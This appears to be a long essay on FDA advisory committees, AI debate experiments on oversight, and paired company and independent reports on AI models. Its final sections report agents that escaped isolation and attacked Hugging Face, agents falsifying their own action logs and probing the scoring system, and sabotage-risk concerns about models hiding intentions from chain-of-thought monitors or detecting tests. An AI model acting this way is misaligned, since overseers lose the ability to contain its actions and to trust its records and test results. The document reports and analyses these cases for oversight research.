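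### From documents to votes, and from votes to results

The ideal study would vary what the committee reads, record how it votes, and then follow patients for years. Existing research covers only parts of this. Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, none of which tested whether the content or tone of a briefing document affects votes. They were looking for influences on approvals, though, so they could have missed studies of votes alone.

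Canen and Iaryczower (2024) come closer to addressing the question in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*. They collected transcripts of FDA advisory committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 and trained a computer program on members' explanations of their votes to identify the language associated with approval or rejection. They then used the program to score what the company's and the agency's presenters had said, so that each answer counted as a signal for or against the product.

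Canen and Iaryczower put these signals into a mathematical model of a committee. In the model, members start with a belief about whether a product is safe and effective, and revise it as they hear the presenters' answers. They can ask for more information or stop and vote. Members differ in how much they fear approving a bad product compared with rejecting a good one.

By the model's estimates, 7 of the 15 committees would eventually make the right recommendation more than 80 percent of the time, and 4 would do so less than half the time. The weak committees did very well with one kind of product, either those that deserved approval or those that did not, and badly with the other. Almost all of their weakness came from members' preferences rather than poor information. If that is right, choosing different members would help those committees more than better briefing documents would.

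Canen and Iaryczower also estimated the effect of giving members less time to question the presenters, and found that recommendations would generally become much less accurate. Members therefore seem to learn a good deal from questioning the FDA and the sponsor beyond what they learn from reading, which is a reason to protect question time even when the documents are excellent.

These results depend unusually heavily on the model. "Right" means matching the model's estimate of whether a product was safe and effective. Canen and Iaryczower inferred that estimate from what people said at the meeting and did not check it against what happened to patients. Approving a drug that everyone described favourably could therefore count as correct even if the drug later proved dangerous.

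The best available post-approval evidence is that withdrawals and boxed warnings fell among drugs that committees recommended after the voting procedure changed in 2007. This does not show whether the drugs that committees opposed turned out worse than the ones they supported.

Someone could make that comparison. According to Forrest and colleagues, Carpenter and others made a similar one for the FDA's review deadlines, and found more safety problems among drugs approved in the two months before a deadline. The sample for votes would be small, since Daval and colleagues found only 20 new drugs approved after a negative vote. Researchers also still couldn't check the committees' advice on drugs that never reached patients.

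None of these studies isolates the effect of having two briefing documents. That is difficult to do because members normally receive both, so researchers have few meetings with only one document for comparison. The concordance figures describe the whole arrangement, including the meeting, the choice of members and the agency's power to ignore the vote, so they are not evidence that the pairing itself helps.

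### Fewer meetings

The share of the FDA's newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee was 55 percent in 2010 and 59 percent in 2011, but had fallen to 6 percent by 2021. The 2010 and 2011 shares were unusually high, but 6 percent is still far below the 2001 to 2010 average, which Ma and colleagues put at 37 percent.

The number of drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Meetings without a vote on a regulatory action, which the FDA uses for questions such as trial design, fell from 14 in 2011 to 1 in 2021. The FDA thus gave up most of its opportunities to ask for general advice before a company had spent years on a trial. Such a meeting might have helped in the camizestrant dispute, which was largely about trial design.

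As Public Citizen explains, the law lets the FDA approve a drug with a new active ingredient without first referring it to an advisory committee, as long as the agency gives its reasons in writing.

Daval and colleagues suggest several explanations for the decline. Meetings take a lot of work, the FDA may have become more selective, and it may rely more on its own reviewers or on experts from industry. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation, because the agency could meet online and had begun cutting back years earlier. Some of the decline may be sensible, since a committee adds little when the evidence is overwhelming. But the FDA itself decides when its judgement needs outside scrutiny. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) quotes a press release in which Daval said the decline raises concerns about how the FDA makes that choice.

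### The dispute over whether to hold them

Senior officials under more than one administration had doubts about advisory committees. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills reported that Robert Califf, then the FDA Commissioner, told an industry meeting in February 2023 that committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes". He wanted their advice but thought that full-time civil servants should decide on approval.

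In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a great deal of work for both the company and the agency. He later appeared to back away from the idea, and he resigned in November. Jefferies nevertheless described the FDA as having decided to phase such meetings out.

After a committee voted against Rexulti for post-traumatic stress disorder in July 2025, no drug committee met for nine months. The total number of advisory committee meetings fell by 65 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to Fierce Biotech. In summer 2025, the FDA also tried a different format, with expert panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause. Critics found the panels one-sided. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told BioSpace that the organisers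 did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion".

In early March 2026 a senior FDA official, whom Fierce Biotech did not name, complained to reporters about committee meetings. He called them costly and slow, and said they "often use oomph and flash instead of scientific truth". He also said that companies put great effort into choosing the public speakers, that some members did not read the material beforehand and asked questions that showed they had not understood the issue, and that some had financial conflicts. Sutter (2026), in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*, noted that the FDA announced the April cancer meeting just afterwards.

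The complaint about preparation has some support, since nearly a third of the former members in the 3D Communications poll said they spent four hours or less on the two documents. Shorter documents and a clear list of disputed points would address this more directly than cancelling the meeting.

The complaint about conflicts of interest also has some basis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants the FDA to do more to protect its committees from them, according to Serebrov (2026), *FDA should do more to protect adcoms from conflicts, GAO says*. But the FDA selects the members and grants the waivers, so it can largely solve this problem itself.

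The evidence gives less support to the other two complaints. If company-sponsored speakers regularly misled committees and the FDA then corrected the mistake, disagreement between the two should be more common after meetings with favourable speakers. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern, although speakers might still sway both the committee and the agency. As for slowness, Lavertu and Weimer found that consulting a committee did not lengthen drug reviews. Their data end in 2006, but the FDA still schedules the meeting within the normal review period.

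Tidmarsh's charge of redundancy is harder to assess because it depends on what the FDA would have decided alone. Without knowing that, a critic can't infer from the 88 percent agreement that the committees tell the FDA what it already knows, and a defender can't infer that the agency values them.

The better argument for the meetings holds even if the votes change nothing. Daval and colleagues point out that a meeting lets the public see how the FDA works and can bring out trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. The FDA now publishes the letters it sends when it declines to approve a product, and these also show its objections, but only after the decision, when a patient, doctor or outside statistician can no longer influence it. A meeting also makes the company and the agency explain themselves to people who can ask awkward questions. Even Harpreet Singh, who criticised the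 discussion of camizestrant, told McKenzie that the application "absolutely" needed a committee.

These benefits justify meetings on difficult or controversial applications, but not a return to 55 percent. A public meeting on a drug that everyone expects to succeed takes up experts' time that would be better used on a harder case.

The FDA has since become more welcoming to its advisers. On 30 September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit committee members and said that the committees inform some of the most consequential decisions in American public health. Recruitment should help with the cancer committee's 2025 shortage of specialists, but it does not commit the agency to consult the new members on any particular application.

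## Whether readers judge better with two accounts than with one

Committee votes cannot show how members would have judged with only one briefing document, but other research is relevant. Economists have worked out when a second account should help a decision-maker, and researchers in AI and law have compared people who received one account with people who received two. Most of this work supports providing a second account. But a second account helps little if its author knows no more than the reader, or if readers accept its conclusions without checking them.

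### What a selective account does to a reader's belief

Suppose a reader gives a drug a 50 percent chance of working. Each trial has a 60 percent chance of success if the drug works and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. A success is therefore three times as likely with a working drug (0.6/0.2), and a failure is half as likely (0.4/0.8).

The company has run six trials and reports only the two that succeeded. A reader who takes this account at face value starts with even odds that the drug works and triples them for each success, reaching 9 to 1, or 90 percent. A second author, who has seen all the company's data, then reports the four failures. Each failure halves the odds, which fall to 9 to 16, or 36 percent. Everything the company wrote was true, but it made the reader much more confident in a drug that the full evidence counts against.

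A more suspicious reader would be harder to mislead. Suppose she knows that the company reports every success and no failures, and thinks the company is equally likely to have run two trials or six. If the drug works, the chance of exactly two successes is 36 percent with two trials and about 14 percent with six. If the drug is useless, the chance is 4 percent with two trials and about 25 percent with six. The average is about 25 percent for a working drug and 14 percent for a useless one, so she would put the chance that the drug works at about 64 percent.

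| What the reader has to go on | Belief that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Two successes, taken at face value | 90% |
| Two successes, with a suspicion that four failures may be missing | 64% |
| Two successes, and a second author who reports four failures | 36% |
| Two successes, and a second author who confirms there were no other trials | 90% |

The last row shows that an honest company can gain from a second account. If the company really had run only two trials, the suspicious reader would stay at 64 percent until someone she trusted confirmed that there were no others.

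The second author could also be selective. If she reported only the four failures, a reader who saw nothing else would put the chance that the drug works at about 6 percent. A reader with both accounts would have all six results and put it at 36 percent. Two one-sided accounts can therefore give a reader all the results, provided that neither author invents any and that each result appears in at least one account.

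### Three models of advice from interested parties

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gives a general model of this situation, in which the parties can withhold evidence but not falsify it. A decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' interests may not need a second party, because he can treat silence as bad news. A company with excellent results will publish them. Readers will then assume that a silent company has something worse, so a company with good results will publish too, and this continues until only the companies with the worst results have any reason to stay silent. In the numerical example, a reader who knew there had been six trials would count the four missing ones as failures and arrive at 36 percent immediately.

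A reader who does not know what evidence to expect cannot reason in this way. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties is not generally enough to protect such a reader, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal whatever the other leaves out. Committee members are somewhere between these two readers, because they know a great deal about medicine but may not know which analyses the sponsor ran.

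The result also depends on the parties being unable to lie. Vaccari (2023) notes that it holds when misreporting is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile, and that in many situations misreporting is not. Misreporting is probably difficult or risky for a sponsor when the agency's reviewers hold the patient-level data.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) consider experts whose advice the decision-maker cannot verify. In their model, a single biased expert withholds a good deal of information. Consulting a second expert helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but not if they are biased in the same direction. This result fits the aducanumab meeting, where the opposing account came from the FDA's statistician and not from the main text of the agency's briefing document.

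The second of the three main models concerns who should gather the evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates the dispute himself. Shin assumes that the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties, and finds that hearing the parties is still strictly better, because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof. If the party more likely to have good evidence offers none, the arbitrator can rule against it. He learns less when his own investigation finds nothing, since he may have missed something.

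The sponsor of a drug already bears this burden, so if it has no evidence on an important point, a committee member can reasonably suspect that the evidence would be unfavourable or that nobody collected it.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a weakness of relying on opposed parties. In the model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. The parties know more, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither procedure is better in every case. A reader who compares only the best point on each side can give one unusual result as much weight as a large body of ordinary ones.

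The third model, in Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), is about the effort of finding evidence for and against a proposal. The decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone has looked and can reward people only according to the decision that follows. If a single investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing, so the decision-maker cannot reward him for the extra work. An investigator who has found evidence on one side also has a reason to stop looking, since evidence on the other side would cancel it.

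Two advocates do not have this problem, because each gains when the decision goes his way and so has a reason to search for evidence on his own side. But both will hide whatever hurts their case. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to rewards that depend on the information people provide as well as on the decision, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators.

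### Experiments with one adviser or two, 2023–2024

Most of the recent experiments come from AI research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser is assigned either the right or the wrong answer, with equal probability, and argues for it. The judge can question the adviser but does not know whether the assigned answer is right.

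*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The advisers, many of them from a university debating team, had read the stories and could quote short passages. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates between two advisers and in 74 percent of sessions with a single adviser. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40 percent of the time. Of the errors judges made with a single adviser, 52 percent involved a failure to get the key evidence from the adviser. In a debate, the opposing adviser could quote that evidence.

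The second adviser made no detectable difference when the AI model GPT-4 argued. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers, so judges often recognized when it was wrong even without an opponent.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI advisers selected for persuasive arguments. This time debate helped both human and AI judges. When the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, judges' accuracy rose in debates but fell when they heard from only one adviser, which is a good reason to worry about a skilled author whose account nobody challenges.

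| Judges and advisers | Two opposed advisers | One adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging AI | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging AI | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI judging AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In all these experiments, the advisers had read a text that the judges had not. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, for which AI judges had the same information as the advisers. Debate produced more accurate judgements than a single adviser on all nine tasks. But on the questions without hidden information, it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Where there was a source text, judges did best when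 they could read it themselves.

Committee members work from summaries, so the experiments with hidden texts are the better comparison for disputes about what the trials found. When both sides accept the figures but disagree about what they mean, the questions without hidden information are the better comparison, and the benefit of a second adviser on those questions is much less certain.

The coin toss also makes the single adviser look worse than a real one, because a sponsor does not choose at random which drug to argue for. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, so they also examined cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The adviser was right on 88 percent of the questions with a source text, 84 percent of the text-only questions without a source text, and 71 percent of the questions with images.

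Judges found a single adviser about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges were much better at rejecting the adviser's wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. A second account is therefore most useful when the first author is often wrong, or when approving something bad would do much more harm than delaying something good.

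### The follow-ups of 2025 and 2026

Readers in the early experiments had no opinions about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with existing views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent after a debate but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent after a session with one adviser.

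In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but barely changed with a single adviser (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so even people who changed their answers at random would have improved. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups, about nine percentage points, is therefore a fairer guide than the debate group's gain. It is close to the ten points found in both earlier experiments with a clear result for human judges.

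Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after reading the arguments were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges, which supports asking committee members to record their confidence with their votes. Pooling several people's votes, especially with more weight given to more confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before a final answer brought no further improvement, but those discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about a committee that has a whole morning to talk.

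Debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people. One model improved from 85 to 90 percent, while another fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could have been chance. An organisation that plans to have an AI model read two briefings and pick the stronger one should not rely on the results for people.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the setup most like an FDA review. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second model could agree or disagree with it. Neither model had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

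Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's objections for itself and did not merely summarise them.

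In one of the unsuccessful combinations, the researchers reviewed correct judgements to see whether the judge had checked the solution. Without a critic, it had done so in 67 to 82 percent of them. With a critic, it had done so in 16 to 31 percent, apparently because it had started to rely on the critic, which was no better at the task. A busy person could plausibly do the same, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models working on problems with definite answers.

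### Whether the authors need to answer each other

In most debates each adviser can respond to the other, whereas a sponsor never answers the FDA's briefing document in writing. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a setup closer to separate briefing documents, called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads an argument for each answer but neither adviser has seen the other's. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest alternative to debate that Arnesen and colleagues tried. Readers can compare the arguments in two accounts even when neither account responds to the other.

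Several results suggest that replies add little. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement produced almost all the benefit and that later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of argument and three. Michael and colleagues' study is a partial exception. In a quarter of the debates that its human judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, so the other side had no chance to correct a false claim.

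The order could matter too, since the FDA usually speaks last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that judges can favour whichever adviser speaks second, although Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect of order.

The lack of a written reply probably reduces the committee's accuracy less than sponsors fear. A reply is still useful for correcting factual mistakes. The experiments hardly test this use, because an AI judge can check a critic's claim about a logic puzzle for itself, while a committee member cannot re-examine a patient's heart tracings from the camizestrant trial.

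### Opposing experts and false balance

Courts often rely on a second expert to expose the weaknesses of the first. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested this with mock jurors who read a trial transcript. The experiment varied the quality of the defence expert's research methods and whether a prosecution expert responded. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at distinguishing sound research from flawed, even when the opposing expert specifically discussed the flaws.

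If committee members reacted this way, a second document would make them reject more drugs, both good and bad. They are less likely than jurors to react this way, since most of them can judge a trial's design themselves. Patient and consumer representatives may be more like the jurors, and any decision-maker without technical training will be too.

A second account can also make a settled matter look open. Critics of journalism call this false balance, for example when a programme gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies that the climate is warming. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments as well as the numbers perceived less agreement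 among the experts and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

In the COVID-19 experiment, people with mainstream views became more accurate after reading arguments for both sides of factual claims, so a balanced format does not always weaken well-founded beliefs. But Rahman and colleagues measured whether people chose the right answer, while Koehler measured how divided people thought the experts were. Someone can choose correctly and still overestimate how much the experts disagree.

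AstraZeneca and the FDA had equal speaking time on camizestrant, and a combined document gives both sides space on every issue. This is reasonable when the outcome is in real doubt. For a minor objection, equal space could make the dispute look more serious than either author believes. Authors can reduce this risk by stating what they agree on and how much each objection would change the decision, though Koehler's results suggest this will not remove it completely.

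### What applies to reviewers who are not opponents

Some of the theory is less relevant to the FDA because its reviewers are supposed to assess an application and may end up agreeing with the sponsor. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, poorly informed readers are protected only if the competing parties have strongly opposed interests. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model search hard for evidence because they want to win, whereas a salaried reviewer gains nothing from a rejection. Reviewers may search just as hard out of professional duty, but the model doesn't imply that they will.

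*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) is a closer theoretical match. It models a leader who can consult an adviser with similar views but less precise information, one who is more biased but better informed, or both. The FDA avoids much of this trade-off between shared views and good information by requiring the sponsor to hand over its data, so its reviewers can be both fairly neutral and well informed.

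Because FDA reviewers have access to the sponsor's data, they can report what the sponsor left out more reliably than a rival in a debate, who may have to guess that it exists. This benefit depends on their willingness to report omissions, which working closely with the sponsor can weaken.

Shin's argument about the burden of proof also holds, because it requires only that the sponsor knows more and that readers draw the right conclusion when the sponsor offers no evidence. The sizes of the experimental effects do not apply to advisory committees, because a ten-point gain among people answering questions about a story they have not read is weak evidence of how many more good decisions a committee of specialists would make. The experiments also provide no right answer to questions such as whether seven extra months without tumour growth are worth the side effects.

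The condition that readers must check the second account may matter most at FDA advisory committees. Members tend to give the agency's document more weight than the sponsor's, and many have little time to check either. Before the discussion begins, an organiser could ask members to name the strongest claim in each document and say how they tested it. The organiser could then find out how often members adopt the agency reviewers' conclusion without checking it.

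## Company and independent reports on the same AI systems so far

AI developers and outside evaluators have published separate reports on the same system a few times, but never for a panel that had to vote. Three pairs of reports come closest to the FDA's practice.

Anthropic reported in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that carries out many-step tasks by itself.) A team from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published a separate account of the attack. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with much less reassuring results than OpenAI's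 own.

| | FDA drug review | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | OpenAI and AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote first | The company | The company | Both at once, but OpenAI read the evaluators' drafts | OpenAI published first |
| What the independent party could see | Data on each patient | The full report, some internal evidence and answers to questions | About 1,300 records of agents at work | The model, before release |
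| Who could cut text | The FDA rules on confidentiality | Anthropic, which cut nothing from the review | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Published together | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, 25 days apart |
| Decision at stake | Approval | None | None | Release, which OpenAI decided |

### A report that changed under review

Anthropic argued in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Opus 4 was very unlikely to take harmful actions on its own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy, and no decision under that policy depended on it.

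METR received a draft on 20 August 2025, and both documents came out on 28 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared:

- the report without redactions
- a draft review by an internal Anthropic team
- sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour
- the internal evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 was below a particular danger threshold.

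METR could not search Anthropic's systems for anything else, so it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that Anthropic had not held back anything researchers would consider essential. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR cannot publish the company's answers.

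Opus 4 can write out its reasoning as it works, called a chain of thought, and Anthropic relied partly on monitoring this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

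In the terms used for drug cases, this was a disagreement about the data themselves. The original records helped settle it, but Anthropic did the checking. An FDA reviewer with the sponsor's data could have looked for the answer without asking the sponsor, and might also have found problems nobody had thought to ask about.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Most of its remaining objections concerned what the evidence meant. For example, Anthropic had found that detected cheating in the model's code declined at the same rate as detected mentions of cheating in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was not learning to hide its cheating. METR replied that it was not obvious what rates to expect if the model were hiding it. Both sides accepted the observation, as AstraZeneca and the FDA accepted the main figures for camizestrant.

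METR classed three of its objections as significant:

- The model might pursue a harmful goal without ever writing about it.
- It might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage along some of the nine routes to harm that it considered.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about the choice of test. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as combining the results of 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made sabotage much more likely, because such a set-up would be impractical and hour-long tasks are still far easier than serious sabotage.

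### What the exchange of drafts removed

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by revising its report or supplying information.

This probably improved the report, and the correction about training pressure certainly did. But readers of the final texts can't tell which objections METR dropped because of new evidence and which it dropped because Anthropic reworded a claim. The draft summaries that the FDA's device centre reportedly exchanges with manufacturers present the same difficulty. METR did at least publish the counts, so readers know that the two sides once disagreed more. Publishing the list of resolved issues, with a line on how Anthropic resolved each, would have been better still.

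Anthropic handled its redactions well. It marked each one where it occurred, gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons, and asked METR to comment publicly on whether they were justified. METR thought they were, and also asked for a summary of one redacted passage about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model. Anthropic then added some detail. At the FDA, committee members see the complete documents, but no outsider publicly confirms that the redacted passages are harmless.

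The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the company would look only for confidential information and would not rule on conclusions about safety. That understanding worked when METR agreed with the company and nothing depended on the result, but a review that opposed a release would test it much harder.

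### Reviews of a moving text

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It has two versions because Anthropic gave METR one text of the report on 11 February and another on 3 March. METR published both versions while it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text, so for a time readers had a review of a text they could not see.

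METR also reviewed Anthropic's wider Risk Report of February 2026, and was more critical this time. It wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

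Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm since February. An evaluator's agreement therefore applies to one model and one version of the report. The FDA avoids most of this problem by setting a date after which the sponsor cannot add to its document.

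### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident and the team from METR and Redwood published a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

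The independent authors explained their terms in unusual detail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Several other questions were out of scope:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
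- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective
- how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

OpenAI initially planned to host the team for two days. It provided about 80 transcripts, the records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and added about 200 during that visit. To check how complete this set was, the team picked random messages from a nearly full copy of those the agents had sent one another, then looked for the senders in the transcripts. Most of the senders were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

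OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit supplied a much larger set. The two sets together, about 1,300 transcripts, covered a little over 90 percent of the activity. Wijk and colleagues learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. They would have missed this, one of their most important findings, in the two days originally planned. They also could not have measured the gap without the separate record of messages, which an evaluator who receives only a developer's selection may well lack.

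OpenAI had practical reasons for some of the limits. It initially declined to supply a broader set of data because assembling it would have taken substantial extra time. The team could not question the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because the company had cut off access to the model after the incident.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They spent the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. There were too many long transcripts for people to read in six days, so Sol did most of the reading. The investigators found several errors in its work, expected that there were others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their reliance on Sol limits the independence of their account more than the free credits do, though they were open about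 it.

### Who edited whom

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the independent report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the authors paraphrased others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

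OpenAI also commented on the drafts more generally, and the authors made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing decisions were also affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stood by their conclusions. Evaluators who depend on an invitation have a reason to go easy on the company that FDA reviewers do not have.

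Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. This reversed the FDA's order, because the company could read the independent report and take it into account, but the evaluators could not respond to the company's. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI also let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way and gave them more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do.

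### Where the two accounts of the attack differ

The reports agree that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and that many of the agents looked for ways to cheat because they were given test questions that could not be solved as intended. The independent report adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

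The main differences come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in which OpenAI set out its own findings, and from the investigators' report.

| Dispute | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to their test questions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked | The data themselves |
| Falsified records | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries | The data themselves |
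| Test questions with no proper solution | 198 of 898, or 22%, never solved | 30 to 40%, an estimate by the test's authors | The choice of analysis |
| How unusual the incident was | An "outlier scenario" | Outside the agreed scope | The amount of evidence |

The dispute about motive is smaller than it looks, because most agents appear to have had both of the disputed motives. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and it labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scoring system for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The main motive still matters, because an agent that looks up answers is cheating on one test, whereas one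 that studies how to deceive the examiner could make many test results worthless.

The two statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only the attempts to fool a grader. The investigators could not ask which it meant, because they had not read OpenAI's sentence. If the two sides had exchanged finished texts a few days before publication, they could probably have resolved this by checking the original records.

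The figures for unsolvable questions probably measure different things. The test's creators estimated how many questions had no solution by the intended method, while OpenAI counted those that no model had answered correctly. According to the investigators, OpenAI's scoring did not check which method an agent had used. An agent could therefore get credit for a question that had no solution by the intended method, which would lower OpenAI's figure.

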